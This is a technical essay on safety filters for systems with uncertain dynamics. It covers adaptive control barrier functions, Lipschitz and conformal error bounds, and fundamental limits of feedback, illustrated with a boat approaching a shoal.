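In *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) found that the flat barrier makes the engine command switch rapidly between zero and the estimated current. Their example is nearly identical to the boat. Outside the chosen distance, the engine is off and the current carries the boat in. Just inside it, the engine pushes the boat back out once the estimate exceeds the true current in size.

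### Treating the estimate as the truth

An obvious way to make the filter less strict is to put θ̂ into the ordinary barrier condition as if it were the true value:

u + φθ̂ ≥ −γh.

Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. On its own, it does not keep the boat safe, even with Taylor and Ames's update law and a gain that meets their bound. With the same numbers as above, the boat crosses the edge after 1.7 seconds and gets 27 cm into the shoal before it turns back.

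The reasoning contains a small error. To keep H nonnegative, the filter would have to enforce Ḣ ≥ −γH, but it can compute only h, which is larger than H whenever the estimate is wrong. Using h in place of H therefore lets H fall faster than is safe. A higher gain does not always help. Taylor and Ames give an example in which the safe set has an edge on both sides, h = 1 − x², and the controller satisfies the relaxed condition. They prove that for any gain and any smooth choice of the permitted rate, the state ends up in an oscillation that leaves the safe set.

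### Paying with a margin

Lopez and colleagues keep the relaxed condition but shrink the safe set. If the error can never exceed c, the filter enforces

u + φθ̂ ≥ −γ·(h − c²/(2G)).

The bracket is never larger than H, so Ḣ ≥ −γH holds, and the exponential argument for ordinary barrier functions applies to H. The price is a margin of

½ × (maximum error)² / gain.

With a maximum error of 1 m/s and a gain of 5, the boat loses the use of 0.1 m of water. The controller must also keep the estimate within the known range of θ, or the error could exceed c. It uses a projection, which stops the estimate at the limit of the range.

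The shrunken set is not invariant in general, although the 2020 theorem describes it as invariant too. For example, suppose the estimate is 0, the true current is −1 m/s, and the boat is exactly 0.1 m from the edge. The filter allows u = 0, so the boat drifts to within about 1.2 cm of the edge before the estimate catches up. It leaves the shrunken set but stays in the original safe set. Lopez and Slotine later restated the theorem, claiming safety only for the original set.

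A jump in θ breaks the guarantee. The error term in H grows with the square of the error, so if someone opens a sluice and the error doubles from 1 to 2 m/s, the required margin rises from 0.1 to 0.4 m. A boat that is 0.2 m out at that moment, and whose filter still uses the old margin, crosses the edge after about 0.12 seconds and goes 15 cm past it, even if the projection allows the estimate to follow the jump. If the current instead drifts slowly, by at most 0.1 m/s each second, and the error stays within 1 m/s, the same calculation adds only 2 cm to the margin.

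For the boat, this kind of adaptation is worse than no adaptation. If the current is known to lie between −1 and 0, the estimate reaches −1 within 0.2 seconds and stays there. With a true current of −0.5 and a captain who keeps heading for the shoal, the boat settles 0.6 m from the edge, while a fixed filter that always assumed −1 would let it settle at 0.5 m. This adaptation can do better where φ times the slope of h changes sign, as in a channel with a shoal on each side, because the estimate then moves in both directions.

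Only measurements can improve the result for the boat. Lopez and colleagues add set membership identification, which keeps only the values of θ that are consistent with every reading. If a reading gives −0.52 m/s and the measurement error is at most 0.05, θ must lie between −0.57 and −0.47. This lowers the maximum error to 0.1 and the margin to 1 mm, and the boat can settle 7 cm from the edge instead of 60 cm. They prove that the system stays safe while the set of possible values shrinks. If θ changes, the old readings exclude the new value. The next reading may then leave no possible value, in which case the controller can detect that an assumption has failed.

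### What limits the gain

A high enough gain makes the margin in the formula as small as you like. Lopez and colleagues treat the choice of gain as a fundamental trade-off, because fast adaptation has well-known side effects. To cut the margin from 10 cm to 1 cm, the boat needs a gain of 50. If its filter runs ten times a second, the estimate can move by 5 m/s between runs, five times the whole range of possible currents, and the engine command would swing from one extreme to the other.

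*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control back to the autopilots of the 1950s and describes an early update law, the MIT rule, that adjusted a controller's parameters in proportion to its tracking error. The rule could make a system unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

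### Data that identify θ

Persistence of excitation means that the data keep varying enough to identify every unknown parameter. Formally, there must be a window length T₀ and a positive number μ such that, over every window of that length,

∫ φ(x)ᵀφ(x) dt ≥ μI,

where the inequality means that the difference has no negative eigenvalue.

Suppose the current varies with distance as θ₁ + θ₂x, so φ = (1, x). If a boat holds its position 2 m from the shoal and measures −0.5 m/s, the reading shows only that θ₁ + 2θ₂ = −0.5. The current could be −0.5 m/s everywhere, or it could be −1.5 m/s at the edge and weaken by 0.5 m/s for every metre further out. The boat has to move to a different distance to distinguish these cases, because more readings at the same spot only repeat the same equation.

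Safety can hold without this condition. The proof for H doesn't require the error to shrink, because the update law cancels the error's effect on H, whatever its size. Otherwise, the controller would sometimes have to make test movements near the shoal to guarantee excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this conflict between probing and caution as a central difficulty of adaptive control since Feldbaum's work around 1960. Without excitation, the boat performs less well because its margin stays large.

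### When the safe set depends on θ

When the engine controls the boat's acceleration, the state also includes w, the boat's speed through the water. The current acts directly on the position, but the engine can affect the position only by first changing w. Engineers call such an uncertainty unmatched. A natural barrier is x + w + θ, the distance plus the speed over the ground, which depends on the unknown current θ. Each time the estimate of θ falls by 0.1 m/s, the computed barrier also falls by 0.1, even if x and w have not changed.

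Taylor and Ames, like Lopez and colleagues, handle this extra term by requiring h to be a barrier for a modified system whose equations contain the slope of h itself. Such an h is hard to construct. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, instead need one ordinary barrier function for each possible θ, and they adjust the gain during the run. They multiply it by a factor v, which starts at 1 and has a fixed upper limit, and use

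v·(h + η) − θ̃²/(2G),

with η a small positive constant. If a change in the estimate alone reduces h + η by 1%, the controller raises v by about 1%, and the product is unaffected. This is how they bring back certainty equivalence, although the filter still includes the margin c²/(2G).

The method assumes that θ is constant and lies in a known closed and bounded set. The basic update law uses the state but not its rate of change. The variable v may reach its limit. The proposed remedies are to reset v, which needs a further safety analysis, or to damp its growth, which weakens the guarantee to a bounded breach. The theorem's guarantee applies to the set computed from the estimate, which may differ from the true set. For example, if the estimated current is zero and the true current is −0.5, the computed set includes a boat that is 0.2 m from the edge and approaching it at 0.7 m/s.

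### Two designs from 2026

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, removes the margin from the filter. His composite function is

−ln(h/(1 + h)) + κV + θ̃²/(2G),

where V measures the distance from the target and κ is a weight. The logarithmic term goes to infinity as h approaches zero. Kamaldar shows that the composite function cannot become infinite in finite time, so h can never reach zero.

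In the resulting update law, one term moves the estimate towards values that predict the measured ẋ, and another moves it in the pessimistic direction with a strength proportional to 1/(h(1 + h)). For the boat, this factor is 0.5 at one metre, 9 at ten centimetres and 99 at one centimetre. The filter can treat the estimate as the true value because adaptation becomes extremely fast near the edge. A real controller running at a fixed rate can only approximate this fast adaptation.

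Kamaldar assumes that θ is constant and that its length is below a known limit. The controller needs a measurement of ẋ, and the measurement error can be any size as long as it is bounded. The proof assumes unlimited inputs, and he leaves slowly changing parameters to future work. His argument would still hold if θ occasionally jumped within the known limit, because each jump adds only a finite amount to the composite function. He does not claim this, and it would still require unlimited inputs and continuous updates.

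He compares the method with a robust filter in three simulations, all with constant parameters:

- In cruise control, the adaptive car kept an average of 0.53 m beyond the required gap, against 6.27 m for the robust one. The friction estimates never converged, because the speed was too steady.
- A robot steering around an obstacle in an unknown drift reached its target in 7.42 seconds instead of 8.40. Its curved path provided enough excitation for the estimates to converge.
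- A drone in a crosswind flew through a 0.4 m gap that the robust filter treated as closed.

The cruise-control comparison overstates the benefit of adaptation. The robust filter guards against every θ of length up to 20, including negative coefficients, which would mean friction that pushes the car forwards. Real friction only slows a car, so a fixed filter that assumed zero friction would also have been safe. By the paper's equations, this filter would have settled between 0.6 and 1.9 m beyond the required gap, depending on the speed of the car ahead. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ruling out impossible values of θ, which requires no learning.

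*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems with limited inputs. The controller has a fallback manoeuvre, such as full throttle away from a shoal. At each step, it uses the current parameter estimate to predict where the fallback would take the system over the next T seconds. It permits an input only if the predicted path stays safe and ends in a region where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely.

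An error in θ distorts this prediction, so the method adds a margin that grows with the horizon. If the error in speed is at most 0.1 m/s and the dynamics under the fallback have a Lipschitz constant of 1 per second, the position error is at most 0.17 m after one second, 0.64 m after two and nearly 15 m after five. The bound is conservative for long horizons. If the optimisation becomes infeasible, the controller switches to the fallback.

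This design assumes that θ is fixed, that each of its components lies in a known interval, and that an estimator supplies a certified bound on the error in each component. Unlike the other designs here, it allows unknown parameters that multiply the input. It does not need persistence of excitation, because uninformative data leave the certified bounds unchanged. In simulation, a quadrotor with six unknown parameters, about 59% heavier than its model, stayed in the safe set, but it flew too low under a version of the controller without adaptation or margins.

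The certificate in that example depends on the measurements and θ satisfying an exact equation, which the estimator uses to calculate how much the error must have shrunk. With a noisy sensor, the calculated bound could go to zero even though the true error does not. The same happens if θ changes after the bound has shrunk.

### When the formula omits a term

Suppose the engineer assumes the current falls to zero at the shoal and models it as d = θx, when the true current is −0.1x − 0.3. At 2 m the current is −0.5 m/s, so an estimate of θ̂ = −0.25 fits every reading there exactly. At the edge, φ = x is zero, so the filter predicts no current whatever the estimate is. With the 0.1 m margin from before, it commands 0.1 m/s away from the shoal. The true current there is −0.3 m/s, so the boat crosses the edge at 0.2 m/s. A higher gain makes this worse because it reduces the margin.

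In the calculation for H, the update law cancels everything except the missing 0.3 m/s, so the boat can end up as much as 0.3/γ metres inside the shoal. Kamaldar's theorem on measurement errors does not cover this case, because the missing current moves the boat, while a sensor that misreads ẋ by 0.3 m/s only disturbs the estimate.

A Gaussian process would at least have a large standard deviation at the edge, where it has no data, but the adaptive filter gives no such warning. Set membership identification would detect the mistake only after the boat had taken readings at both 2 m and 1 m, since no single θ fits both.

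Control engineers have long known about the general problem. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite 1982 work by Rohrs and others, after which the field recognised that the standard update laws were not robust to bounded disturbances or unmodelled dynamics. Researchers responded with command signals that keep the data varied, or with modified update laws. Neither remedy helps the boat at the edge, where θ has no effect on the prediction. The boat is safe again if the filter also subtracts an error bound of 0.3 m/s for whatever the formula leaves out, but the update law cannot provide this bound.

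## Lipschitz bounds, neural models and conformal prediction

A Lipschitz constant can supply an error bound without any formula for the residual. Suppose the boat has read a current of z₁ at the point x₁, and the reading is wrong by at most ν. Then the current at any other point satisfies

|d(x) − z₁| ≤ L·|x − x₁| + ν.

If the filter uses its nearest reading as the estimate, the right side is the error bound e. This bound holds with certainty as long as L and ν are correct and the current hasn't changed since the reading. A neural network may predict the current much better between readings, but bounding its error requires further assumptions.

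### The distance to the nearest reading

The boat can combine readings as in set membership identification, by keeping only the values consistent with every reading. For example, suppose L = 0.3 m/s per metre and ν = 0.05 m/s, and the boat has measured a current of −0.5 m/s at 2 m and −0.3 m/s at 1 m. At 1.5 m, the first reading puts the current between −0.7 and −0.3 m/s, and the second puts it between −0.5 and −0.1 m/s, so it must be between −0.5 and −0.3 m/s. If no value is consistent with every reading, L or ν is too small or the current has changed.

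A boat that moves at 2 m/s and takes ten readings a second is at most 0.2 m from its nearest reading, so e is at most 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 m/s. This simple rule is good enough to approach the shoal when the current is smooth and steady.

A Lipschitz bound L works badly where the current changes sharply. Suppose the current strengthens by 1 m/s across a ledge one centimetre wide. L must then be at least 1/0.01 = 100, and even with perfect readings, keeping the error to at most 0.2 m/s requires a reading within 0.2/100 = 0.002 m. Covering a ten-metre stretch takes 2,500 readings, compared with 8 when L is 0.3. At ten readings a second, the boat could move at only 2 cm/s. It would have to move this slowly over the whole stretch, because L does not show where the ledge is.

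Such an L can't be reliably estimated from readings either. Two readings ten centimetres apart, one on each side of the ledge, give a slope of 10 rather than 100.

The number of readings also grows quickly with the number of states. With ten readings along each axis, the boat needs ten in total and a quadrotor model with twelve states needs a trillion. In practice, a filter needs a tight bound only near the states the machine visits.

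The same kind of bound can determine how long a reading stays useful. If the current at a fixed place can change by at most 0.1 m/s each second, a reading that is ten seconds old adds 1 m/s to e. This doesn't work when a sluice opens suddenly, because the current's rate of change then has no such maximum.

### A network, an error bound and a filter at three speeds

*Neural Barriers* uses a neural network as the estimate d̂ and adds it to the nominal model:

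ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d̂(x).

In this neural differential equation, the network supplies part of the rate of change, and a numerical solver uses the rate to predict the next state. Training adjusts the network until the predicted states match the measured ones. Training therefore doesn't require computing ẋ from noisy positions, and the measurements can arrive at irregular intervals.

Training is too slow to fit inside a control step, so three processes run side by side:

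- The safety filter runs 100 times a second, with the latest network and the latest error bound.
- Conformal prediction recalculates the error bound ten times a second from the network's recent errors.
- Training delivers a new network twice a second. It uses a queue of recent data, which covers 10 seconds in the simulations and about 60 seconds in the flights.

Whenever the program receives a new network, it discards the stored errors and collects new ones on data from after the update, because a network's errors on its own training data would be misleadingly small.

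The boat's filter would use d̂ and e in the barrier condition as before. Avoiding an obstacle is harder for a quadrotor, because its motors act on acceleration and the filter has to use the second derivative of h. That derivative generally contains both the residual and its slope. The paper uses the network's slope for this term, but the conformal bound doesn't cover errors in that slope. This problem doesn't arise when wind affects only the acceleration, because the true slope term is then zero.

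### The theorem and its four Lipschitz constants

The true residual is never measured directly, so the theorem works from errors in the predicted state. Let L_d and L_n be the Lipschitz constants of the true residual and of the network, and let v and v̂ be the top speeds of the true and predicted paths, which are the Lipschitz constants of those paths in time. Suppose the predicted state is within q of the true one with probability at least 1 − α/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

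|d̂(x) − d(x)| ≤ (L_d·v + L_n·v̂)/2 + (L_n + 2)·q.

The proof relies on an error in the rate accumulating into an error in position. If the prediction is within q at both ends of a one-second interval, the error accumulated over that second is at most 2q. The error in the rate can change by at most L_d·v + L_n·v̂ per second, so a very large error at the start would accumulate to more than 2q. The extra L_n·q covers the difference between evaluating the network at the true state and at the predicted one. The prediction can fail at each end with probability α/2, so the probability that it fails at one or both ends is at most α.

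For the boat, with both residual constants at 0.3 and both speeds at 2 m/s, the error bound is 0.6 + 2.3q. Even with perfect predictions, the bound is 0.6 m/s, so the boat can never settle closer than 0.6 m to the shoal, however much data it collects. With the one-centimetre ledge, the first term alone is over 100 m/s. According to the paper, a large Lipschitz constant makes the controller overly conservative.

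Much of this caution comes from using a one-second interval. With an interval of T seconds, the same argument replaces 2q by 2q/T and multiplies the first term by T. If q is one centimetre, an interval of 0.18 seconds lowers the boat's bound from about 0.62 to 0.22 m/s. The proof also seems mismatched with the method, because the proof requires accurate predictions at two moments a second apart, but the method calibrates its predictions only one sample ahead.

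A more serious limitation is that the proof treats d as a fixed function of the state, bounding its change by L_d times the distance travelled, while the paper claims a guarantee even when d changes over time. Adding the maximum drift rate to L_d·v + L_n·v̂ would easily account for a slow drift, but a sudden jump in d would not be easy to handle.

As in the work of Dhiman and colleagues, the probability does not cover a whole trip. With α = 0.1, the level used in the flights, the risks of ten control steps, or a tenth of a second, add up to 1. The flights used a tighter bound than the theorem's, calculated from differences between successive measured states. This bound is valid only if those differences estimate the residual well. In some flights, h fell slightly below zero.

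### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction gives q in the theorem, and gives e directly in the version used in flight. Suppose the boat has recorded 99 errors of its current estimate. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among them. It therefore exceeds the 95th smallest of the past errors with probability at most 5%. With fewer than 19 past errors, the method gives no finite bound at the 5% level.

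The argument needs no Lipschitz constant or kernel, and it works for any network. The current can even be a discontinuous function of the state, provided that past errors include crossings of the discontinuity as often as future errors will. A boat approaching a ledge for the first time doesn't meet this condition, because its next reading comes from water unlike any it has measured, and its route there depended on its earlier estimates.

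*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) weakens the exchangeability assumption by giving recent errors more weight. The latest error gets weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ between 0 and 1. The next error, still unknown, gets weight 1 and is treated as infinite. After a long run the weights add up to 1/(1 − ρ), so the infinite value has a 1 − ρ share of the total weight. The error bound is the smallest number for which the errors at or below it have at least a 1 − α share.

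Their theorem guarantees coverage, the probability that the bound holds for the next error, of at least

1 − α − (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …).

Here wᵢ is the share of the i-th past error. Δᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole error sequence before and after that error trades places with the upcoming error. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The sum in brackets bounds the coverage gap, the shortfall below the target, and is zero when the errors are exchangeable.

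### Forgetting after a jump in time

Suppose a sluice opens and the boat has taken k readings since. The errors from before the jump still carry a share of

(1 − ρ)·(ρᵏ⁺¹ + ρᵏ⁺² + …) = ρᵏ⁺¹.

If the errors are independent, the coverage gap is at most this share, which Barber and colleagues round up to ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.95, the share is 0.95 just after the jump and falls below 0.05 only after 58 new readings. For a target of 90%, the theorem therefore guarantees no coverage at first and 85% after those 58 readings.

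The bound can react much sooner when errors grow. Suppose the old errors were at most 0.05 m/s and every new one is 1.5 m/s. With α = 0.1, the bound rises to 1.5 m/s after the second new reading, because the small errors then carry less than 90% of the weight. If errors of 1.5 m/s are instead followed by small ones, the bound stays at 1.5 m/s for all 58 readings. The filter therefore becomes conservative faster than it relaxes, which is safer than the reverse.

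Even a fast update can come too late. If the program recalculates the bound ten times a second, the old one may stay in force for a tenth of a second. If a boat is resting 5 cm from the edge of the shoal when the current goes from −0.5 to −2 m/s, it will be 9 cm inside the shoal by the time the bound changes.

A larger ρ allows rarer failures, but readings from the old current affect the filter for longer. The last column of the table assumes that the errors are independent and that their distribution drifts by at most 0.001 in total variation per reading. Under these assumptions, Barber and colleagues bound the gap by 2 × 0.001/(1 − ρ).

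| ρ | Finite bound impossible for failure levels below | Readings until the old share is below 5% | Limit on the coverage gap under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 13 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.95 | 5% | 58 | 4 points |
| 0.99 | 1% | 298 | 20 points |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2,994 | over 100 points, so no guarantee |

An engineer who wants the bound to fail less than once in a thousand readings therefore needs a ρ above 0.999, and must wait about 3,000 readings for the old current's influence to fade.

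In a simulation with 2,000 data points and two abrupt changes, Barber and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 83.5%, and its coverage dropped steeply after each change. Weighting the errors with ρ = 0.99 raised the average to 88.4%, and weighting the training data as well raised it to 90.6%. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, weighting the errors raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. All these figures are averages over whole runs, so they combine periods of good coverage with the periods just after a change.

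*Neural Barriers* takes its weights from this work but states the coverage as at least 1 − α, without the gap. That bound would be correct if the errors were exchangeable, but the paper describes this assumption as too strong for its data. Weighting often makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it.

Emptying the error store helps here because it removes errors from before a jump when the next network arrives, within about half a second. But it also leaves the store nearly empty after each update. The paper gives no value for ρ, but with ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the formula yields no finite bound until 13 new errors have come in.

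Old data loses influence much more slowly in the training queue than in the error store. If the boat estimated the current as the average of its last 60 seconds of readings, its estimate would still be wrong by 1.25 m/s ten seconds after the jump, and by 0.75 m/s after thirty. The error bound would have to stay that large in the meantime. No choice of weights guarantees coverage at the first moment after the jump. Barber and colleagues say that if the next data point comes from a distribution unlike the past data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

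### Controlling the average instead

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data arise, and in return they guarantee less. Their method calculates the error bound from a working failure level αₜ, which it adjusts after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − mₜ).

Here α is the target, η is a step size, and mₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working level, which widens the next bound, while a success raises the level slightly.

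Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT). The tests used α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, which makes this bound 181/T. It falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about three minutes at 100 steps a second.

The proof relies on αₜ never going far below 0 or far above 1. When αₜ falls below 0, the error bound becomes infinite, so a miss is impossible and αₜ rises again. The same reasoning applies in reverse above 1. Each miss lowers αₜ by a fixed amount, which limits how many misses can accumulate. But for the boat, no engine could satisfy the filter with an infinite error bound. The average miss rate stays on target only because the method can use bounds that are useless to the controller.

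A bound that holds only as a long-run average can fail many times in a row, and the system can leave the safe set during those failures, which forward invariance rules out. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, so starting from 0.1 it takes 23 misses in a row to make the bound infinite. All 23 can happen if each error is larger than every earlier one, and at ten readings a second they take 2.3 seconds. A boat that is one metre out when the current strengthens by 1.5 m/s, and whose filter still uses a bound of 0.05, can cross the edge in about half a second.

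Gibbs and Candès chose their step size for daily stock-market forecasts, and a controller could use a larger one. With η = 0.05, three misses are enough, but the bound then varies widely from step to step.

The method also raises the share of misses to α when it would otherwise be lower. While the boat's estimate has no misses, αₜ rises by 0.0005 at every step, so the error bound shrinks and the filter becomes less conservative until misses begin.

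Most misses are harmless, because underestimating the current does no damage when the boat is far from the shoal. But the average gives a miss at the edge of the shoal the same weight as one in open water, and it applies only if the boat keeps sailing after a miss.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on 12 stocks, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, through the 2008 financial crisis. It kept coverage near 90%, measured over 500 trading days (about two years), while a fixed failure level did not. Coverage of 90% over 500 days still allows 50 misses, which could include several bad weeks in a row.

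*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that forcing average coverage to its target too quickly can make the bound worse at individual moments. When the data are independent and identically distributed, an algorithm that only has to reach the target at a rate of 1/√T or slower can do about as well at each moment as ordinary conformal prediction. Requiring a faster rate worsens performance at individual moments. The fixed-step method of Gibbs and Candès enforces a rate of 1/T, and under that requirement the typical deviation at each moment need not shrink, however long the system runs. The bound keeps oscillating between too wide and too narrow, even when the environment doesn't change.

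Later versions of the method react faster to distribution shifts. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), by the same two authors, gives guarantees over shorter periods. Extending these to coverage at one moment again requires a Lipschitz assumption, on how the probability of coverage varies with the failure level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) keeps the original method's long-run average guarantee.

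### Counting severe breaches more heavily

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that the original update reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace mₜ with

mₜ·(1 + ωc),

where c is the cost of the resulting breach, from 0 for a safe state to 1 for the worst, and ω is a weight that the engineer chooses. With α = 0.1, η = 0.005 and ω = 10, a miss that leads to the worst possible breach lowers the working level by 0.0545. Two of these make the error bound as wide as it can go, instead of 23.

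The long-run share of steps outside the safe set is provably at most α, and the average cost is provably at most α/ω. With the numbers above, these limits are 10% and 0.01. A system could have the worst kind of breach once every 110 steps and still satisfy both limits. At 100 steps a second, that is nearly one breach per second.

The proof also assumes that the filter has an allowed input in every state the system can reach, including states outside the safe set. The filter requires the next predicted h to be at least as large as the error bound, so a boat 10 cm inside the shoal would have to be back in safe water one step later. With steps of a tenth of a second, the boat would have to move at more than 1 m/s over the ground. Wu and colleagues suggest that a recovery manoeuvre such as emergency braking can satisfy the assumption, but braking doesn't move a boat off a shoal it has already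 entered.

They designed their simulations so that leaving the safe set would improve task performance. On MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, they set α to 0.1 and ran 10,000 steps. The original method spent 5.98% of the steps outside the safe set, and the cost-aware one spent 1.53%, or about 150 steps. Wu and colleagues argue that strict invariance is often unattainable when the dynamics are unknown and changing. Where a breach does little harm and can be reversed, an engineer may need only a limit on the frequency and average cost of breaches.

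A guarantee can also be probabilistic and still apply at every step. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers the probability that the system stays safe throughout a fixed number of future steps, and its controller keeps the expected value of this probability at or above 1 − ε at all times. This is much closer to forward invariance than a long-run average is. However, the method needs a stochastic model of the dynamics with unknown parameters, and a probability distribution over those parameters that an estimator updates during operation. If the distribution gives almost no weight to a current of −2 m/s when the sluice opens, the calculated probability of safety stays high until the estimator adjusts to the new current.

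## Limits on what feedback can learn, and the cost of sudden change

With all the methods so far, the filter relies on outdated data for a while after someone opens a sluice. Better algorithms can shorten that period, but some limits apply to every algorithm. Most of the known limits concern a weaker goal than safety, keeping the state bounded, or within some finite range for ever. If no controller can keep a system bounded, none can keep it in a safe set of finite size, such as a channel with a shoal on each side.

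### How much uncertainty feedback can handle

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, study the system

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

The controller measures the output y at every step and chooses the input u. The noise w has a limited but unknown size, and f is unknown apart from a limit on its steepness. This limit is the generalised Lipschitz constant L, the lowest slope for which some finite number A satisfies

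|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| + A

for every pair of points. (Strictly, any slope above L will do.) With A = 0 this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

A feedback law here is any rule that computes u from the measurements so far, with no limit on memory, computing power or the size of u. If L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, a single law keeps every such system bounded from every starting point. If L is at or above that value, every law fails for some permitted f, wherever the system starts.

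Suppose the boat takes a reading once a second. The input can cancel everything known about the boat's motion, so f only has to describe how far the current carries it between readings. A current that changes by 0.3 m/s per metre gives L = 0.3, far below the limit. A current that jumps from −0.5 to −2 m/s at some position satisfies the condition with L = 0 and A = 1.5, and L is zero for every other bounded function too. A jump in f as the state changes therefore does not count towards this limit, even though a function with such a jump has no finite kernel norm and no ordinary Lipschitz constant.

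The jump does affect accuracy. In *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, Li and Shi (2017) prove a bound on the eventual distance from the target, and this bound grows with A. For this boat, it is 1.5 m plus a term for the noise. A boat trying to hold its position one metre from the shoal could therefore end up half a metre inside it, even though its position remains bounded.

### Why the limit is 3/2 + √2

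At each step, the control law that achieves the limit finds the past output closest to the present one and uses the effect f had then to estimate its effect now. The controller chooses an input that cancels this estimated effect. If the two outputs are within a chosen distance of each other, it also steers toward its target. Otherwise the estimate may be poor, so it steers toward the middle of the range of outputs it has visited, because near that range it will have better data for the next step.

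To see how this can fail, ignore A and the noise, and suppose an output lands a distance a beyond all earlier ones, so that the visited range now has width R. The estimate at the new output can be wrong by up to L·a. The controller aims for the middle, which is R/2 from either end, so the next output can land at most L·a − R/2 beyond the range. If every output lands as far out as possible, the successive overshoots a₁, a₂, … satisfy

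aₙ₊₁ = (L + ½)·aₙ − L·aₙ₋₁.

Xie and Guo trace the limit to an equation of this type. When (L + ½)² is less than 4L, its solutions oscillate, so an overshoot eventually becomes negative. This means the output has landed inside the range, and the range stops growing. The inequality holds for L between about 0.09 and 3/2 + √2. For smaller L, the overshoots shrink to zero.

For example, suppose two outputs are one metre apart. With L = 2, the next overshoots are at most 1.5, 1.75 and 1.38 m, and the one after that is negative. With L = 3, they can be 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9 m, and they keep growing. Aiming somewhere other than the middle doesn't help, because an unfavourable f can then overshoot further at one end.

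Even with L = 2, the range grows from 1 m to 5.6 m before it stops. This successful law can therefore run the boat onto a shoal 3 m away.

### Known formulas and higher dimensions

The limits remain even when the formula is known except for a constant, as in adaptive barrier functions. In *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo considers a system with Gaussian noise and a residual θ·f(y), where θ is an unknown constant and f is a known function that grows like yᵇ. If b is below 4, estimating θ by ordinary least squares is enough to stabilise the system. If b is 4 or more, the output has a positive probability of growing faster than exponentially under every feedback law.

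This result depends on the noise. Without it, the controller could work out θ exactly and cancel the residual, however steep f is. With noise, even the best estimate is slightly wrong, and the steep function magnifies the error at each step. More unknown constants make the problem harder: by Guo's criterion, no control law can stabilise θ₁y³ + θ₂y² when both constants are unknown, although one could stabilise either term alone. Xie and Guo note that these difficulties arise because the controller acts only at intervals. In continuous time, adaptive controllers can stabilise systems with such steep growth.

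The limit also falls as the state gains dimensions. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that a sharp limit exists for every number of dimensions and never rises as dimensions are added. The limit is at least 1.4 in two dimensions, below 1.141 in a hundred, and below 1.02 in a thousand, and it approaches 1. At or above the limit, every feedback law fails for some function with an ordinary Lipschitz constant, even without noise.

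In one dimension, a new output can leave the visited range only at its two ends, but in a hundred dimensions a state can be far from every earlier one in many more directions. The nearest measurement is therefore often a poor guide. Liu also analyses a simple nearest-neighbour law that applies in any dimension. For twelve dimensions, as in a quadrotor model, his formula guarantees success only for L up to 1.00016, though the true limit may be higher.

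Connections between units can also lower the limit. Li and Shi consider a network of units that share the same unknown f, where each unit's next state depends on its neighbours. The limit is 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of the links into any unit. If ten neighbours influence a unit with a weight of 1 each, the limit is about 0.29. Each unit can make its own decisions without lowering the limit further if it sees data from the whole network. It can also do so with only its neighbours' data if it knows the highest and lowest states in the network.

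### How often the controller must measure

In these discrete-time results, L is a slope per step, so measuring more often reduces it. Guo gives a direct result for a continuous-time system, ẋ = f(x) + u, whose controller reads the state every T seconds and holds the input constant in between. The unknown function satisfies

|f(x)| ≤ L·|x| + c.

If L·T exceeds 7.53, no controller can keep all such systems bounded. At L·T = 8, the state at least quadruples with every reading in the worst case. If L·T is below log 4, or about 1.39, a suitable controller exists. Guo leaves open whether one exists for the values in between.

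For a current that strengthens by up to 0.3 m/s per metre, a reading every 4.6 seconds is enough to guarantee boundedness, but one every 26 seconds is not. The constant L limits only how fast the current grows with distance, so a steep ledge makes no difference. Boundedness does not keep a boat out of the shoal, however. The boat that ran its filter every 1.5 seconds had L·T = 0.45, well within the limit, and still ended up a metre inside the shoal. To prevent this, the engineer needs a margin for the motion between readings, like the one Breeden and colleagues calculate.

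### Random switching that the controller cannot see

The theorems above assume that f stays the same. Guo also covers systems that switch at random among a finite number of linear regimes, when the controller cannot observe which regime applies. In the simplest case,

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + noise,

where A is either A₁ or A₂ and changes from one to the other with probability p at each step. Some feedback law keeps the mean square of x bounded exactly when

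(A₂ − A₁)²·p(1 − p) < 1.

The two regimes can therefore differ by at most 2 when p = 0.5, 3.3 when p = 0.1 and 10 when p = 0.01.

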